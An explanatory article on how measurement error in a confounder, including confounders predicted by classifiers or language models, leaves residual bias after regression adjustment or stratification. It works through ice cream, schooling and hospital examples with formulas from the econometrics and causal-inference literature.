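# Why adjusting for a noisy or predicted confounder leaves confounding behind

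## What do confounding, adjustment and measurement error mean?

Confounding occurs when one variable influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, so that the two are correlated whether or not either affects the other. In a common example from introductory statistics courses, more people die in a city's pools on summer days when its shops sell more ice cream. Hot weather leads more people to buy ice cream and more people to swim, but the ice cream itself doesn't cause the deaths. When an analyst compares only days of equal temperature, the link between sales and deaths disappears.

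*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) varies the example by replacing thermometer readings with people's ratings of how hot each day felt. These ratings track temperature loosely, since one person may call "warm" what another calls "very hot". Days with equal ratings therefore still differ in temperature. The hotter ones still have more ice cream sales and more deaths, so comparing days with equal ratings leaves part of the false link between sales and deaths. The size of that part depends on a few quantities defined below.

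### Confounders and adjustment

The treatment, T, is the variable whose effect an analyst wants to know, even if nobody administers it. The outcome, Y, is the variable it may affect. A confounder, U, is a common cause of both. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) uses an example in which the treatment is smoking, the outcome is life expectancy and the confounder is occupation, since a person's job may influence both whether they smoke and how long they live. The crude estimate is the association between T and Y with no allowance for U. It is good enough in a randomised trial, because chance alone decides who gets the treatment. But nobody can ethically assign people to smoke, so researchers observe what people do and then adjust for confounders.

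Adjustment means comparing treated and untreated units that have the same value of some variable. Researchers can do this by stratification, which sorts units into groups with equal values and compares within each group, or by matching each treated unit with a similar untreated one. They can also use weighting, which counts some units more heavily than others so that the treated and untreated groups have the same mix of values. They most often use regression, which is also the easiest method to analyse.

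A linear regression of Y on T finds the straight line that predicts Y from T with the smallest average squared error. The slope of that line is the regression coefficient of T, the difference in Y that goes with a one-unit difference in T. When a second variable is added to the regression, the coefficient of T becomes the difference in Y that goes with a one-unit difference in T when the second variable stays the same. The blog post *Why "controlling for a variable" doesn't (usually) work* (Dynomight, 2022) illustrates this with invented data on five people. Regressing their weight in kilograms on their drinks per day gives a coefficient of −4.5, meaning that each additional daily drink goes with 4.5 kg less weight. When daily calories (in thousands) are added to the regression, the coefficient of alcohol becomes +0.3 and that of calories is 24.0. In nearly all published work, "controlling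 for" a variable means adding it to the regression in this way.

The arithmetic cannot show whether adjusting for calories was right. If eating more makes people drink more and also makes them heavier, then food is a confounder and adjusting for it helps. But if drinking makes people eat more, food is a step on the path from alcohol to weight, and adjusting for it hides a real effect. Dynomight points out that both accounts can produce the same data. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that reversing the arrow between the two variables leaves every correlation unchanged. So the claim that U is a common cause always comes from knowledge outside the data. In what follows, U is the only common cause and the analyst knows it, so the only problem is error in recording U.

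### What happens when the confounder is missing

Suppose the outcome follows the linear model

Y = βT + γU + ε

Here β is the true effect of the treatment and γ is the effect of the confounder on the outcome. The noise ε contains everything else that affects Y and is uncorrelated with T and U. All variables have mean zero, which removes the intercept and changes nothing else. An analyst who observes U can recover β by fitting this equation to enough data.

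An analyst without U can only regress Y on T. To find the slope that results, split U into a part that moves in proportion to T and a remainder:

U = δT + R

The number δ is the slope of U on T, and R is uncorrelated with T by construction. (δ describes an association and not an effect. Temperature moves ice cream sales, and one can still ask how much hotter the days of high sales are.) Substituting this into the model gives

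Y = βT + γ(δT + R) + ε = (β + γδ)T + (γR + ε)

Nothing in the last bracket is correlated with T, so the slope of Y on T is β + γδ. The term γδ is the bias from leaving U out. It is zero only if U has no effect on the outcome or no association with the treatment, and it is positive when γ and δ have the same sign. The bias does not depend on the number of observations, so a larger sample makes the estimate of β + γδ more precise without bringing it closer to β.

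Econometricians call this the omitted-variable bias formula and statisticians call it Cochran's formula. Ding (2024) reports in *Linear Model and Extensions* that David Cox credited it to a 1938 paper by William Cochran, who credited Ronald Fisher. Ding also proves algebraically that it holds exactly for the fitted coefficients in any dataset, whether or not the model is true. In Dynomight's table of five drinkers, calories fall by about 0.2 thousand with each extra daily drink, so the formula gives 0.3 + 24.0 × (−0.2) = −4.5, which matches the slope that made alcohol seem to reduce weight.

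### Most confounders reach the analyst as proxies

The formula applies when an analyst has no information about U. Far more often, the analyst has some. A proxy, W, is a recorded or predicted variable that the analyst uses in place of U, as the heat ratings were used in place of temperature.

In *Measurement Induced Confounding*, Perrett and Kanopka (2026) discuss the effect of attending college on income, and suppose for simplicity that motivation is the only confounder. Motivated people are more likely to go to college, and they would earn more even if they didn't go. Motivation can't be measured directly, so a researcher gives people a questionnaire, with a hundred items in their example, and either adds up the answers or uses a statistical model to turn them into a score. Any textbook on causal inference requires the researcher to have measured all the confounders. Perrett and Kanopka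 stress that this requirement also includes measuring them without error, which usually goes unstated. Studies adjust for mathematical ability, personality, well-being and depression in the same way, yet the field that specialises in measuring such traits assumes that the scores contain error.

Socioeconomic status raises the same difficulty, because parental education and family income are only imperfect proxies for it. In *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026) mention the Coleman Report, a well-known American study of educational opportunity from the 1960s. The report found that school resources explained little of pupils' achievement after adjusting for family background and proxies for socioeconomic status. Later experiments and natural experiments found that class size and teacher quality do matter. Dalal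 and colleagues reasonably conjecture that imperfect proxies may be one reason for the conflict.

The biostatistician Thomas Lumley argued in *Barren proxies* (2013) that measurements of physical quantities differ only in degree from measurements of motivation or status. Judea Pearl, a founder of the modern theory of causal diagrams, had warned against adjusting for a "barren proxy", a variable that the confounder affects but that itself affects neither treatment nor outcome. Adjusting for such a variable does not in general remove the confounding. Lumley replied, "Examined sufficiently closely, almost every variable in statistics is a barren proxy." An air pollution monitor, for example, traps particles on a filter and weighs them, and those particles can no longer affect anyone's lungs. Similarly, the drop of blood in a glucose meter takes no further part in the body's chemistry. A measurement's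 value for adjustment depends on how closely it follows the thing measured, and on whether it would still do so if someone intervened to change that thing. Lumley adds that no simple yes-or-no test exists for this.

An imperfect record is sometimes the right variable to adjust for. *Quantitative Bias Analysis for a Misclassified Confounder* (2020) describes doctors who prescribe antidepressants after looking at a patient's recorded use of benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives. The record omits what patients buy over the counter, and the doctor may not know about those purchases. If the record is what influenced the prescription, adjusting for it removes the confounding despite its errors. In the ice cream case, adjusting for the ratings leaves some confounding behind, because people buy ice cream in response to the heat and not to the ratings.

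A newer kind of proxy is the predicted confounder, a guess at U that a model makes from other data. For example, someone studying smoking may have no record of people's occupations but may have their social media posts, and Keith and colleagues review methods for extracting occupation from the text. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives an example from remote sensing, where computer vision algorithms predict land cover from satellite images. Political scientists now use language models to score the slant of news articles or the emotion in a speech. Canen and Enamorado (2026) observe in *When Predictions Become Regressors* that most researchers then put the score into a regression as if it were the true value. They attribute the error in such scores to two sources. The model may have learned a somewhat wrong relation between the text and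 the concept, and its output may also vary between queries because of random steps in the computation or small changes in the prompt. According to Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, ignoring the errors can bias an analysis substantially even when the labels are more than 90 percent accurate.

### Kinds of error, and how to measure its size

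How much damage a proxy does depends on the kind of error it contains as well as the amount. The simplest kind is classical error:

W = U + noise

The noise has mean zero and is unrelated to U and to every other variable in the problem. In a thought experiment from psychology, quoted by Zoh and colleagues, a person's true score is the average they would get over infinitely many independent sittings of the same test, and the noise is the difference between today's score and that average. Berkson error reverses the relation, so that U = W + noise and the noise is unrelated to the recorded value W. It occurs, for instance, when researchers assign every worker in a group the same average exposure and the workers' true exposures vary around it.

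Measurement error may also depend on the treatment or the outcome. It is nondifferential if, given the true confounder, it carries no information about either. Usage varies slightly. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* (2014) defines nondifferential error only by its independence from the outcome, while Dalal and colleagues state the condition on the treatment as a separate assumption. Classical error as defined above meets both conditions.

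Self-reported diet data can violate these assumptions. Zoh and colleagues note that Americans underreport their energy intake by hundreds of kilocalories a day. If everyone underreported by the same amount, only the intercept of a regression would change. But the shortfall varies with age, smoking, education and body mass index, among other things, so the error in reported intake is differential when body mass index is the outcome.

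For classical error a single number describes the amount. The reliability λ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true confounder:

λ = Var(U) / Var(W) = Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(noise))

The reliability λ is 1 for a perfect measurement and 0 for pure noise. It equals the squared correlation between W and U, and also the correlation between two measurements of the same U with independent noise. Researchers can therefore estimate it by repeating the measurement on some of the participants, even though they can't observe U. Psychologists conventionally accept a reliability of about 0.8 for a scale made of several questions. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that a single question from a typical six-question scale with that reliability would have a reliability of only about 0.4. Some proxies are far less reliable. Zoh and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of five large studies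 in which self-reports explained less than 10 percent of the variance in true energy intake.

### A linear example

We can work through the ice cream case with round numbers. Let T be ice cream sales, U temperature, Y pool deaths and W the heat ratings, with T and U scaled to variance 1.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of treatment on outcome | β | 0 |
| Effect of confounder on outcome | γ | 1 |
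| Correlation of treatment and confounder | | 0.5 |
| Slope of confounder on treatment | δ | 0.5 |
| Variance of the noise in the proxy | | 0.25 |
| Reliability of the proxy | λ | 0.8 |

The slope δ equals the correlation because both variances are 1. The proxy is W = U + noise with classical error, so its variance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 and its reliability is 1/1.25 = 0.8. That reliability is respectable by the psychologists' convention and twice that of the ratings in Westfall and Yarkoni's version. The correlation between W and U is about 0.89.

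If we leave temperature out, the crude slope is β + γδ = 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Each extra unit of ice cream sales is associated with half a unit more deaths, even though ice cream has no effect on deaths.

Adjusting for temperature itself removes this bias completely. We can see this with the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, which Ding's textbook covers at length. The coefficient of T in a regression that includes U equals the slope of Y on what remains of T after removing the part that U predicts. Here that remainder is T − 0.5U, and its covariance with the outcome, Y = U + ε, is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. The adjusted slope is therefore zero, which matches T's true effect on Y.

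Now suppose the analyst has only the ratings, W, and regresses Y on T and W instead of T and U. With the true temperatures, U, the regression would have given a coefficient of 1 for the confounder and 0 for the treatment. The noise in W changes the confounder's coefficient, which in turn changes the treatment's coefficient.

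## Why does noise in a variable shrink its estimated effect?

A regression of pool deaths on the heat ratings alone, without ice cream, shows what the noise does. Ice cream has no effect on deaths in the linear example, so the outcome is Y = γU + ε, and a regression on the true temperature U would give a slope of γ = 1.

### One noisy regressor

With a single regressor, the least-squares slope is the covariance of regressor and outcome divided by the variance of the regressor. The noise in W = U + noise is unrelated to U and to ε, so the covariance is the same as it would be for the true temperature:

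Cov(W, Y) = Cov(U + noise, γU + ε) = γ Var(U)

The variance of W, however, is Var(U) + Var(noise). Dividing one by the other gives

slope of Y on W = γ Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(noise)) = λγ

The slope on the noisy variable is the true slope times the reliability, so in the example it is 0.8 instead of 1. Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". As with omitted-variable bias, more data doesn't remove it.

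Days with extreme ratings show the same thing. Of the days that people rated 2 units hotter than average, some really were that hot, and others were milder days on which the raters happened to feel the heat more. Because a high rating partly reflects upward noise, the average temperature on these days is only about 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units above normal. Deaths depend on the temperature, not the rating, so they too are only about 1.6 units above normal. The fitted line therefore rises by only 1.6 when the rating rises by 2.

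Now suppose that the thermometer is exact but officials miscount the deaths at random. The miscounts are unrelated to temperature, so they don't change the covariance, and the denominator is now the variance of the true temperature, which contains no noise. The slope stays at 1. The difference arises because regression in effect groups the days by the regressor and averages the outcome within each group. Errors in the outcome cancel within a group and cost only precision, whereas errors in the regressor put days into the wrong group. (Berkson error in the regressor acts like noise in the outcome and leaves this slope unchanged.)

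Gelman (2024), in *Simulation to understand measurement error in regression*, simulated 1,000 points to show a class that noise in the regressor shrinks the estimated slope, while noise in the outcome does not. The regressor was spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the true slope was 0.3. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the outcome leaves the expected slope at 0.3. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 to the regressor gives it a reliability of about 8.3/(8.3 + 16) = 0.34, so the slope falls to about 0.1. Gelman first explained the fall by saying that noise spreads the points out horizontally and scrambles their order, but then agreed with a reader that noise in the outcome scrambles the order too. The horizontal spread is the better explanation, and it matches the algebra, in which the noise appears only in the denominator.

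Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, reports that at MIT he called attenuation the "Iron Law of Econometrics" because estimates are usually smaller than expected. He cites David Card's review of research on how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings, in which measurement error often lowered the estimates by 25 to 33 percent. When the noisy variable is the one whose effect a researcher wants to know, many researchers regard attenuation as a safe kind of mistake, because if the estimate is still clearly different from zero, the true effect is probably larger. This reasoning doesn't extend to a noisy confounder, which is included to remove bias from the treatment's estimated effect. Part of what the confounder's coefficient loses reappears in the treatment's coefficient.

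### Adding an accurately measured treatment

We now put ice cream sales, T, back into the regression and assume that shops record them exactly. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the coefficient of W is the slope of Y on the part of W that T does not predict.

To find that remainder, regress W on T. The ratings are the outcome in this regression, where noise does no harm, so the slope is δ = 0.5, just as it would be for the true temperature. Subtracting δT from W leaves

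W − δT = (U − δT) + noise = R + noise

where R, as before, is the part of temperature that sales do not predict. R and the noise are both uncorrelated with T, so the covariance of this remainder with Y is γ Var(R), whatever the effect of the treatment. Dividing by the variance of the remainder gives

coefficient of W = γ Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(noise)) = γ(1 − θ)

with

θ = Var(noise) / (Var(R) + Var(noise))

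Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2019) write the result in this form in *Poorly Measured Confounders are More Useful on the Left*. In the linear example, T and U have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, so Var(R) = 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Then θ = 0.25/(0.75 + 0.25) = 0.25, and the coefficient of the ratings is 0.75.

This is lower than the 0.8 of the one-regressor case, although the ratings are just as noisy. Ice cream sales predict a quarter of the variance of temperature but none of the noise, so taking out what they predict removes a quarter of the signal and leaves all of the noise. The ratio of signal to noise falls from 1 : 0.25 to 0.75 : 0.25.

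The loss grows quickly as the treatment and the confounder become more closely related. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the coefficient would be 0.59 when the correlation between sales and temperature is 0.8, and 0.43 when it is 0.9. Adding other accurately measured variables that predict temperature, such as the month, would lower the coefficient further. So the reliability in a questionnaire's manual is at best an upper limit on the share of the confounder's coefficient that remains in a regression with other variables.

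Hausman describes a similar loss in studies that follow the same people or firms over time. These studies remove everything constant about each person or firm to eliminate confounding by stable characteristics. But much of the true variation in a variable such as income or schooling lies in stable differences between people, while the error may be new at each measurement. Removing those differences can then leave mostly noise.

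Researchers often check a study by adding a possible confounder to the regression and seeing whether the treatment's coefficient moves. If the confounder is poorly measured, the coefficient moves too little and the study looks more robust than it is. Pei and colleagues' main point is that regressing the noisy confounder on the treatment is generally a more powerful check. The confounder is then the outcome, where noise does not shrink the slope, so the slope still tends to δ.

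### From Spearman's correction to a general formula

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the term attenuation in 1904, for correlations. Noise in either variable lowers a correlation, since a correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both. If λ_W and λ_Y are the reliabilities of the two measurements and their errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, then

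observed correlation = true correlation × √(λ_W λ_Y)

Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by that square root. With the heat ratings and an exact count of deaths, the observed correlation is √0.8, or about 0.89, times the true one. Spearman estimated the reliabilities from two measurements of each variable. George Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* derives the correction and warns that "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen" the gap between the observed and the true correlation.

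Economists came to the problem through Ragnar Frisch, who in the 1930s modelled every recorded economic quantity as a true value plus an error, with the laws of economics holding between the true values. Meijer and colleagues credit Frisch's 1934 work with a classical result about a single noisy regressor. Regress W on Y instead of Y on W, and take one over the slope. This gives

Var(Y) / Cov(W, Y) = γ + Var(ε) / (γ Var(U))

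If γ is positive, the ordinary slope λγ is at most γ, and the reciprocal of the slope from regressing the noisy variable on the outcome is at least γ. The two regressions therefore bracket the true slope, even when the reliability λ is unknown. Hausman, who dates the result to 1921, adds that the lower limit divided by the upper one equals R², the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. In surveys of people or firms, R² is often about 0.3, which makes the upper limit more than three times the lower.

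After Frisch, most economists set the problem aside for decades. Griliches (1974), in *Errors in Variables and Other Unobservables*, offers several explanations. Economists mostly used data that someone else had collected, so they did not feel responsible for its quality. Their data were usually totals for a whole industry or country, in which they expected random errors to cancel. They were also busy trying to separate several economic relations that hold at the same time, and they had no good remedy for measurement error. Interest revived when economists began to analyse records of individual people, where errors do not cancel. Griliches says his explanation is partly autobiographical, but the statistical point about totals and individuals applies to any field that moves to finer data.

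Henri Theil (1965) analysed regressions with two noisy regressors, using formulas that hold approximately when the errors are small. He found that the influence of one regressor is partly allocated to the other. Cooper and Newhouse (1971) said the literature had neglected regressions with more than one noisy variable, and extended the analysis from one regressor to two and then to any number. Levi's *Errors in the Variables Bias in the Presence of Correctly Measured Variables* (1973) shows that when one regressor is noisy and any number of others are exact, the noisy one's coefficient always shrinks towards zero. The linear example also has one noisy regressor and the rest exact, so the fall from 1 to 0.75 is an instance of Levi's result.

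Garber and Klepper (1980), in *Extending the Classical Normal Errors-in-Variables Model*, named two effects of noise in a regression where two of several regressors are noisy. The "own" effect is the shrinkage of a variable's coefficient because of its own noise. "Smearing" is the spread of bias from one noisy variable to the coefficients of others, which they also call "picking up" when the other variable is exact. Zvi Griliches, in a 1986 handbook chapter first circulated as *Data Problems in Econometrics*, wrote that in the two-variable case the bias in the noisy variable's coefficient is "transmitted" to the other variable's coefficient.

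Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, reviews these results and covers all of them with one formula, for any number of regressors of which some or all contain classical error. As the sample grows, the estimated coefficients tend to

(V + Σ)⁻¹Vβ

Here β is the column of all the true coefficients, not just the treatment's. V is the matrix of variances and covariances of the true regressors. Σ is the same matrix for the errors, with zeros off the diagonal because the errors are unrelated to each other. Vβ contains the covariances of the regressors with the outcome, which noise does not change. V + Σ contains the variances and covariances of the recorded regressors, and noise inflates only the variances, which are on the diagonal. The formula is the matrix form of the one-regressor result and reduces to λγ when there is one regressor.

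In the linear example, the formula amounts to two equations for the coefficients b_T and b_W that the regression tends to:

1.0 b_T + 0.5 b_W = 0.5

0.5 b_T + 1.25 b_W = 1.0

The noise affects only the 1.25, which would be 1.0 if people could rate the heat perfectly. Subtracting half of the upper equation from the lower one gives b_W = 0.75, as before.

Abel splits the bias into two parts. One is a common factor that shrinks every coefficient by the same proportion, but it equals 1 and has no effect if any regressor is measured exactly. The other is "weight shifting", in which a noisy variable loses weight and the variables correlated with it gain or lose some. In our example the treatment is measured exactly, so weight shifting accounts for all the shrinkage. If the sales figures also had noise with variance 0.25, the common factor would be about 0.95. Yet the coefficient of the ratings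 would rise slightly, from 0.75 to 0.76, because noisy sales figures predict less of the temperature, so adjusting for them removes less of the signal from the ratings.

Abel proves that noise in one variable can also produce a nonzero coefficient on another variable that has no effect on the outcome and is uncorrelated with every variable that has one. It only has to be correlated with another irrelevant variable that is itself correlated with the noisy one.

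### When the coefficient need not shrink

Levi's guarantee covers a single noisy regressor with classical error in a linear model. It can fail if any of these conditions does.

A noisy confounder's coefficient can grow or change sign when the treatment is also noisy and has a large effect of its own. In the ice cream example, suppose each unit of true sales adds 2 to deaths and the recorded sales have noise with variance 1, while the ratings' noise variance stays at 0.25. Abel's formula then gives 0.94 for the treatment instead of 2. The ratings' coefficient is 1.22, above the true value of 1, because the ratings pick up more of the treatment's effect than they lose of their own. If the treatment effect is instead −2 and the confounder effect is 0.5, the same noise gives the ratings a coefficient of about −0.06.

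In practice the direction is often unclear. Patteson and Wolfle (1981), in *Specification Bias in Causal Models with Fallible Indicators*, studied a model of educational attainment and concluded that with several regressors neither the direction nor the size of the bias is predictable. *Biases in estimates of air pollution impacts* (2023) describes a dilemma for researchers who want the effects of several pollutants but have only error-prone measurements. If they include one pollutant, they get omitted-variable bias, and if they include them all, they get a measurement-error bias whose direction is hard to establish. William Greene's econometrics textbook likewise states that when more than one variable contains error there is "very little that can be said". The disagreement with Abel is mostly about what one may assume. Anyone who knows V, Σ and β can calculate the bias exactly, but an analyst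 seldom knows Σ and is trying to find β.

Economists had usually found that ignoring ability makes the return to schooling look too high, because more able people stay in school longer and earn more. Griliches (1977), in *Estimating the Returns to Schooling*, found that this conclusion changes when the model also allows for error in recorded schooling and for a correlation between schooling and the unexplained part of earnings.

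Error related to the true value can also enlarge a coefficient. Suppose people avoid the ends of the rating scale, so that W = 0.5U + noise, with a noise variance of 0.1. The covariance of the ratings with deaths is 0.5 and the variance of the ratings is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35, so the slope of Y on W alone is 0.5/0.35 = 1.43. The compressed scale inflates the slope by more than the noise shrinks it. Without noise, the slope would be 2, which is the effect of temperature in different units. A coefficient above the true effect therefore does not by itself mean that the proxy is bad.

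When a variable has only two values, any error in recording it depends on the true value, because a true 1 can only be recorded too low and a true 0 only too high. Hausman notes that the slope on a single misclassified yes-or-no variable is still biased downwards, which Dennis Aigner proved in 1973.

Error related to the outcome is harder to reason about. If people rate the heat from memory, they may remember a day as hotter because someone drowned on it. The error's positive covariance with ε then adds to the numerator of the slope. With a covariance of 0.4 and the original noise variance of 0.25, the slope of deaths on ratings alone is (1 + 0.4)/1.25 = 1.12. A negative covariance would push it below 0.8. Hausman adds that the two regressions also fail to bracket the true slope here, so the data set no limits on it.

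The rule that noise in the outcome is harmless can fail in nonlinear models. Logit and probit models, for example, estimate a curve for the probability that a yes-or-no outcome is a yes. If 5 percent of the true yeses and 5 percent of the true noes are recorded wrongly, the probability of a recorded yes runs only from 0.05 to 0.95, and a model that ignores this fits the wrong curve. In simulations that Hausman describes, misclassifying as few as 2 percent of outcomes could bias the estimates significantly even in large samples.

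Noise in a regressor changes the shape of a curve as well as its steepness. Suppose heat has no effect on deaths up to some threshold and a strong effect above it. Some days that people rated just below the threshold were really above it and had extra deaths, so deaths plotted against the ratings start to rise before the threshold. In that range the estimated effect of heat is larger than the true effect of zero, and above the threshold the curve is too flat.

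## Why does adjusting for a noisy confounder leave confounding behind?

In the linear example, noise lowers the coefficient of the heat ratings from 1 to 0.75. The regression therefore subtracts too little of temperature's influence from the link between ice cream and deaths, and the rest stays in the coefficient of ice cream.

### How much confounding remains

Cochran's formula gives the exact amount. It holds for the coefficients of any regression, so we can write it with the ratings W in place of the temperature U:

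slope of Y on T alone = coefficient of T + (coefficient of W × slope of W on T)

The slope on the left is the crude estimate, β + γδ. The coefficient of W is γ(1 − θ), and the slope of W on T is δ, because noise in W does no harm when W is the outcome. Rearranging gives

coefficient of T = β + γδ − γ(1 − θ)δ = β + γδθ

Adjustment reduces the bias from γδ to γδθ, so θ is the share of the confounding that remains. In the linear example, θ is 0.25 and the crude bias is 0.5, which leaves a false effect of 0.125. The bias does not depend on the true effect β, so the estimate is off by the same amount whether or not the treatment works. Pei and colleagues state the result in this form and trace it to a 1972 paper by McCallum and to Garber and Klepper.

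Comparing days with the same rating gives the same number. If temperature and noise are both normally distributed, temperature still varies among such days, with a variance of 0.2 compared with 1 across all days. The hotter days still tend to have higher sales. Among days with the same rating, a day with one more unit of sales is 0.125 units hotter on average, compared with 0.5 across all days. Each unit of heat adds one unit of deaths, so each unit of ice cream sales appears to add 0.125 units of deaths.

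The economist Miles Kimball puts the result in words in a blog post. According to Kimball, in *Adding a Variable Measured with Error to a Regression*, the estimate with a noisy control is a weighted average of two others, the one with a perfect control and the one with no control at all:

coefficient of T = (1 − θ) × β + θ × (β + γδ)

The same weights apply to the coefficient of every other variable in the regression, as long as only the one control is noisy. With classical error, the adjusted estimate therefore always lies between the crude estimate and the true effect. If adjusting for the ratings moves an estimate from 0.5 to 0.125, adjusting for the temperature would move it further in the same direction. The proof assumes that the error doesn't depend on some third factor.

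### What makes the remaining share large or small

With T and U scaled to variance 1 and correlation r, we can express θ through the reliability λ. The part of U that T does not predict has variance 1 − r². Since λ = 1/(1 + Var(noise)), the noise has variance (1 − λ)/λ. Putting both into the definition of θ and multiplying top and bottom by λ gives

θ = (1 − λ) / (1 − λr²)

The table applies this to the linear example and to variations on it, with γ = 1 and no true effect throughout.

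| Correlation r | Reliability λ | Crude false effect | Remaining share θ | False effect after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

A reliability of 0.8 leaves more than 20 percent of the confounding whenever treatment and confounder are correlated, because the denominator is then below 1. At r = 0.5, a single survey question with a reliability of 0.4, like the one Westfall and Yarkoni considered, leaves two thirds. Reducing the share to 5 percent would require a reliability of about 0.96, which few questionnaires reach.

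The last row shows that a higher correlation between treatment and confounder raises both the crude bias and the share of it that remains after adjustment. With the same ratings, the false effect rises from 0.125 to 0.33.

Dalal and colleagues make this point with a version of the bias in which some terms are observable:

bias = γ × Var(noise) × (slope of T on W) / (variance of T that W does not explain)

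In the linear example, the slope of sales on ratings is 0.4 and the unexplained variance is 0.8, so the bias is again 1 × 0.25 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.125. An analyst can calculate the slope and the unexplained variance without observing U. A proxy that predicts the treatment well is therefore a warning sign, because any error it contains will cause more bias.

They apply the formula to smoking and lung cancer, with a poverty index as the proxy for socioeconomic status. In American health surveys, smoking was more closely tied to poverty in 2015–16 than in 1971–74, so they conclude that recent estimates of smoking's effect are more sensitive to leftover confounding. The size of the change is doubtful because the two surveys probably recorded the index in different units. For men, the coefficient of the index went from −0.0001 to −0.064, but its standard error also grew 200-fold, while the standard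 error for education only about doubled. If the older survey used hundredths, the coefficient still grew about sixfold, which supports a weaker form of their conclusion.

Adjusting for an accurate covariate that predicts the confounder can reduce the total bias while raising θ, the share of confounding that the noisy measurement leaves behind. Suppose the season has a correlation of 0.6 with temperature and no other connection to sales or deaths. Adjusting for season alone lowers the false effect from 0.5 to 0.35. Adding the ratings lowers it to 0.113, slightly better than the 0.125 from the ratings alone. But the ratings now leave 32 percent of the confounding they were meant to remove, up from 25 percent, because the season has already accounted for part of their signal. A rise in θ is therefore no reason to drop a good covariate. In simulations from *Measurement Error and Nonlinear Confounding*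 (Song and Hong, 2026), a covariate strongly correlated with the confounder lowered the bias from 0.171 to 0.122.

θ depends only on population variances, not on the number of observations, so more data again improves only the precision of the estimate. If ε has variance 1, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of ice cream runs from about −0.11 to 0.36 with 100 days of data, and from 0.10 to 0.15 with 10,000 days, which excludes the true effect of zero.

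### The path that stays open

Pearl's causal diagrams lead to the same conclusion without any algebra. A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct cause. In the ice cream case, arrows run from temperature to sales, to deaths and to the ratings:

T ← U → Y, and separately U → W

Sales and deaths are associated because of the path through U. Pearl calls it a back-door path because it starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. Holding a common cause constant blocks the path through it, which is why adjusting for temperature works. The ratings, W, are off this path, at the end of a separate arrow out of U, so holding them constant leaves the path open. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, concludes that adjusting for W cannot give an unbiased estimate "regardless of sample size".

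This argument doesn't assume linear relationships or normal distributions, so it also covers yes-or-no variables and curved relationships. But it doesn't show how much confounding remains, because the diagram is the same for an almost perfect thermometer and a nearly worthless survey question.

Rescaling W does not close the path. Multiplying the ratings by 0.8 restores the correct slope of 1 in a regression of deaths on ratings alone, but it doesn't change which days have equal ratings, so the coefficient of ice cream stays at 0.125. Pearl shows that in the linear model no function of W can replace the missing confounder. Someone who knows the error rates can still recover the true effect, but by a different calculation from ordinary adjustment. Perrett and Kanopka draw the same kind of diagram for their motivation questionnaire. The answers are effects of motivation, and any score is computed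 from the answers, so neither the score nor the full set of answers lies on the path from college to income.

The diagram also shows when adjusting for the flawed record is enough. For the doctors who prescribe antidepressants on the basis of recorded sedative use, the path is T ← W ← U → Y, and adjusting for W blocks it. *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) gives influenza vaccination in elderly people as an example of the opposite case. A doctor can see how frail a patient is and may base the decision on that, while the researcher's database contains only a rough indicator of frailty. The analyst therefore needs to know what information people used to choose the treatment.

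### A classifier that is right 90 percent of the time

Many predicted confounders are labels, so every variable in this example is yes or no. Suppose there are 10,000 hospital patients, half of them severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80 percent of the severe patients and 20 percent of the others. Later, 60 percent of the severe patients and 20 percent of the others return to hospital, and these rates are the same whether or not the patients took the drug, so the drug has no effect.

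The treatment appears harmful in the crude comparison. Of the 5,000 treated patients, 4,000 are severe, and 2,400 + 200 = 2,600 return, or 52 percent. Of the 5,000 untreated patients, 1,000 are severe, and 600 + 800 = 1,400 return, or 28 percent. The difference of 0.24 is due entirely to confounding.

The researcher has no record of severity, so a classifier is used to label each patient as severe or not severe from the doctors' notes. It correctly labels 90 percent of the severe patients and 90 percent of the others, and its mistakes are unrelated to the drug or to later returns to hospital. The researcher then compares treated and untreated patients with the same label.

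| Label | Drug | Patients | Truly severe | Share returning to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | 3,700 | 3,600 (97%) | 0.589 |
| Severe | No | 1,300 | 900 (69%) | 0.477 |
| Not severe | Yes | 1,300 | 400 (31%) | 0.323 |
| Not severe | No | 3,700 | 100 (3%) | 0.211 |

Within each label the treated patients do worse by 0.112. Stratifying on the label has therefore left 0.112/0.24, or 47 percent, of the confounding.

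The table shows why a few classification errors leave so much confounding behind. The classifier wrongly labelled 500 patients as severe. Doctors seldom treat patients who are not severe, so 400 of these 500 went untreated. Doctors usually do treat severe patients, so only 900 of the patients correctly labelled severe went untreated. The 400 errors therefore make up 31 percent of the untreated patients with this label, while the other 100 make up 3 percent of the treated ones. The classifier has the same error rate for everyone, but its errors make up a larger share of the group that has fewer correctly labelled patients.

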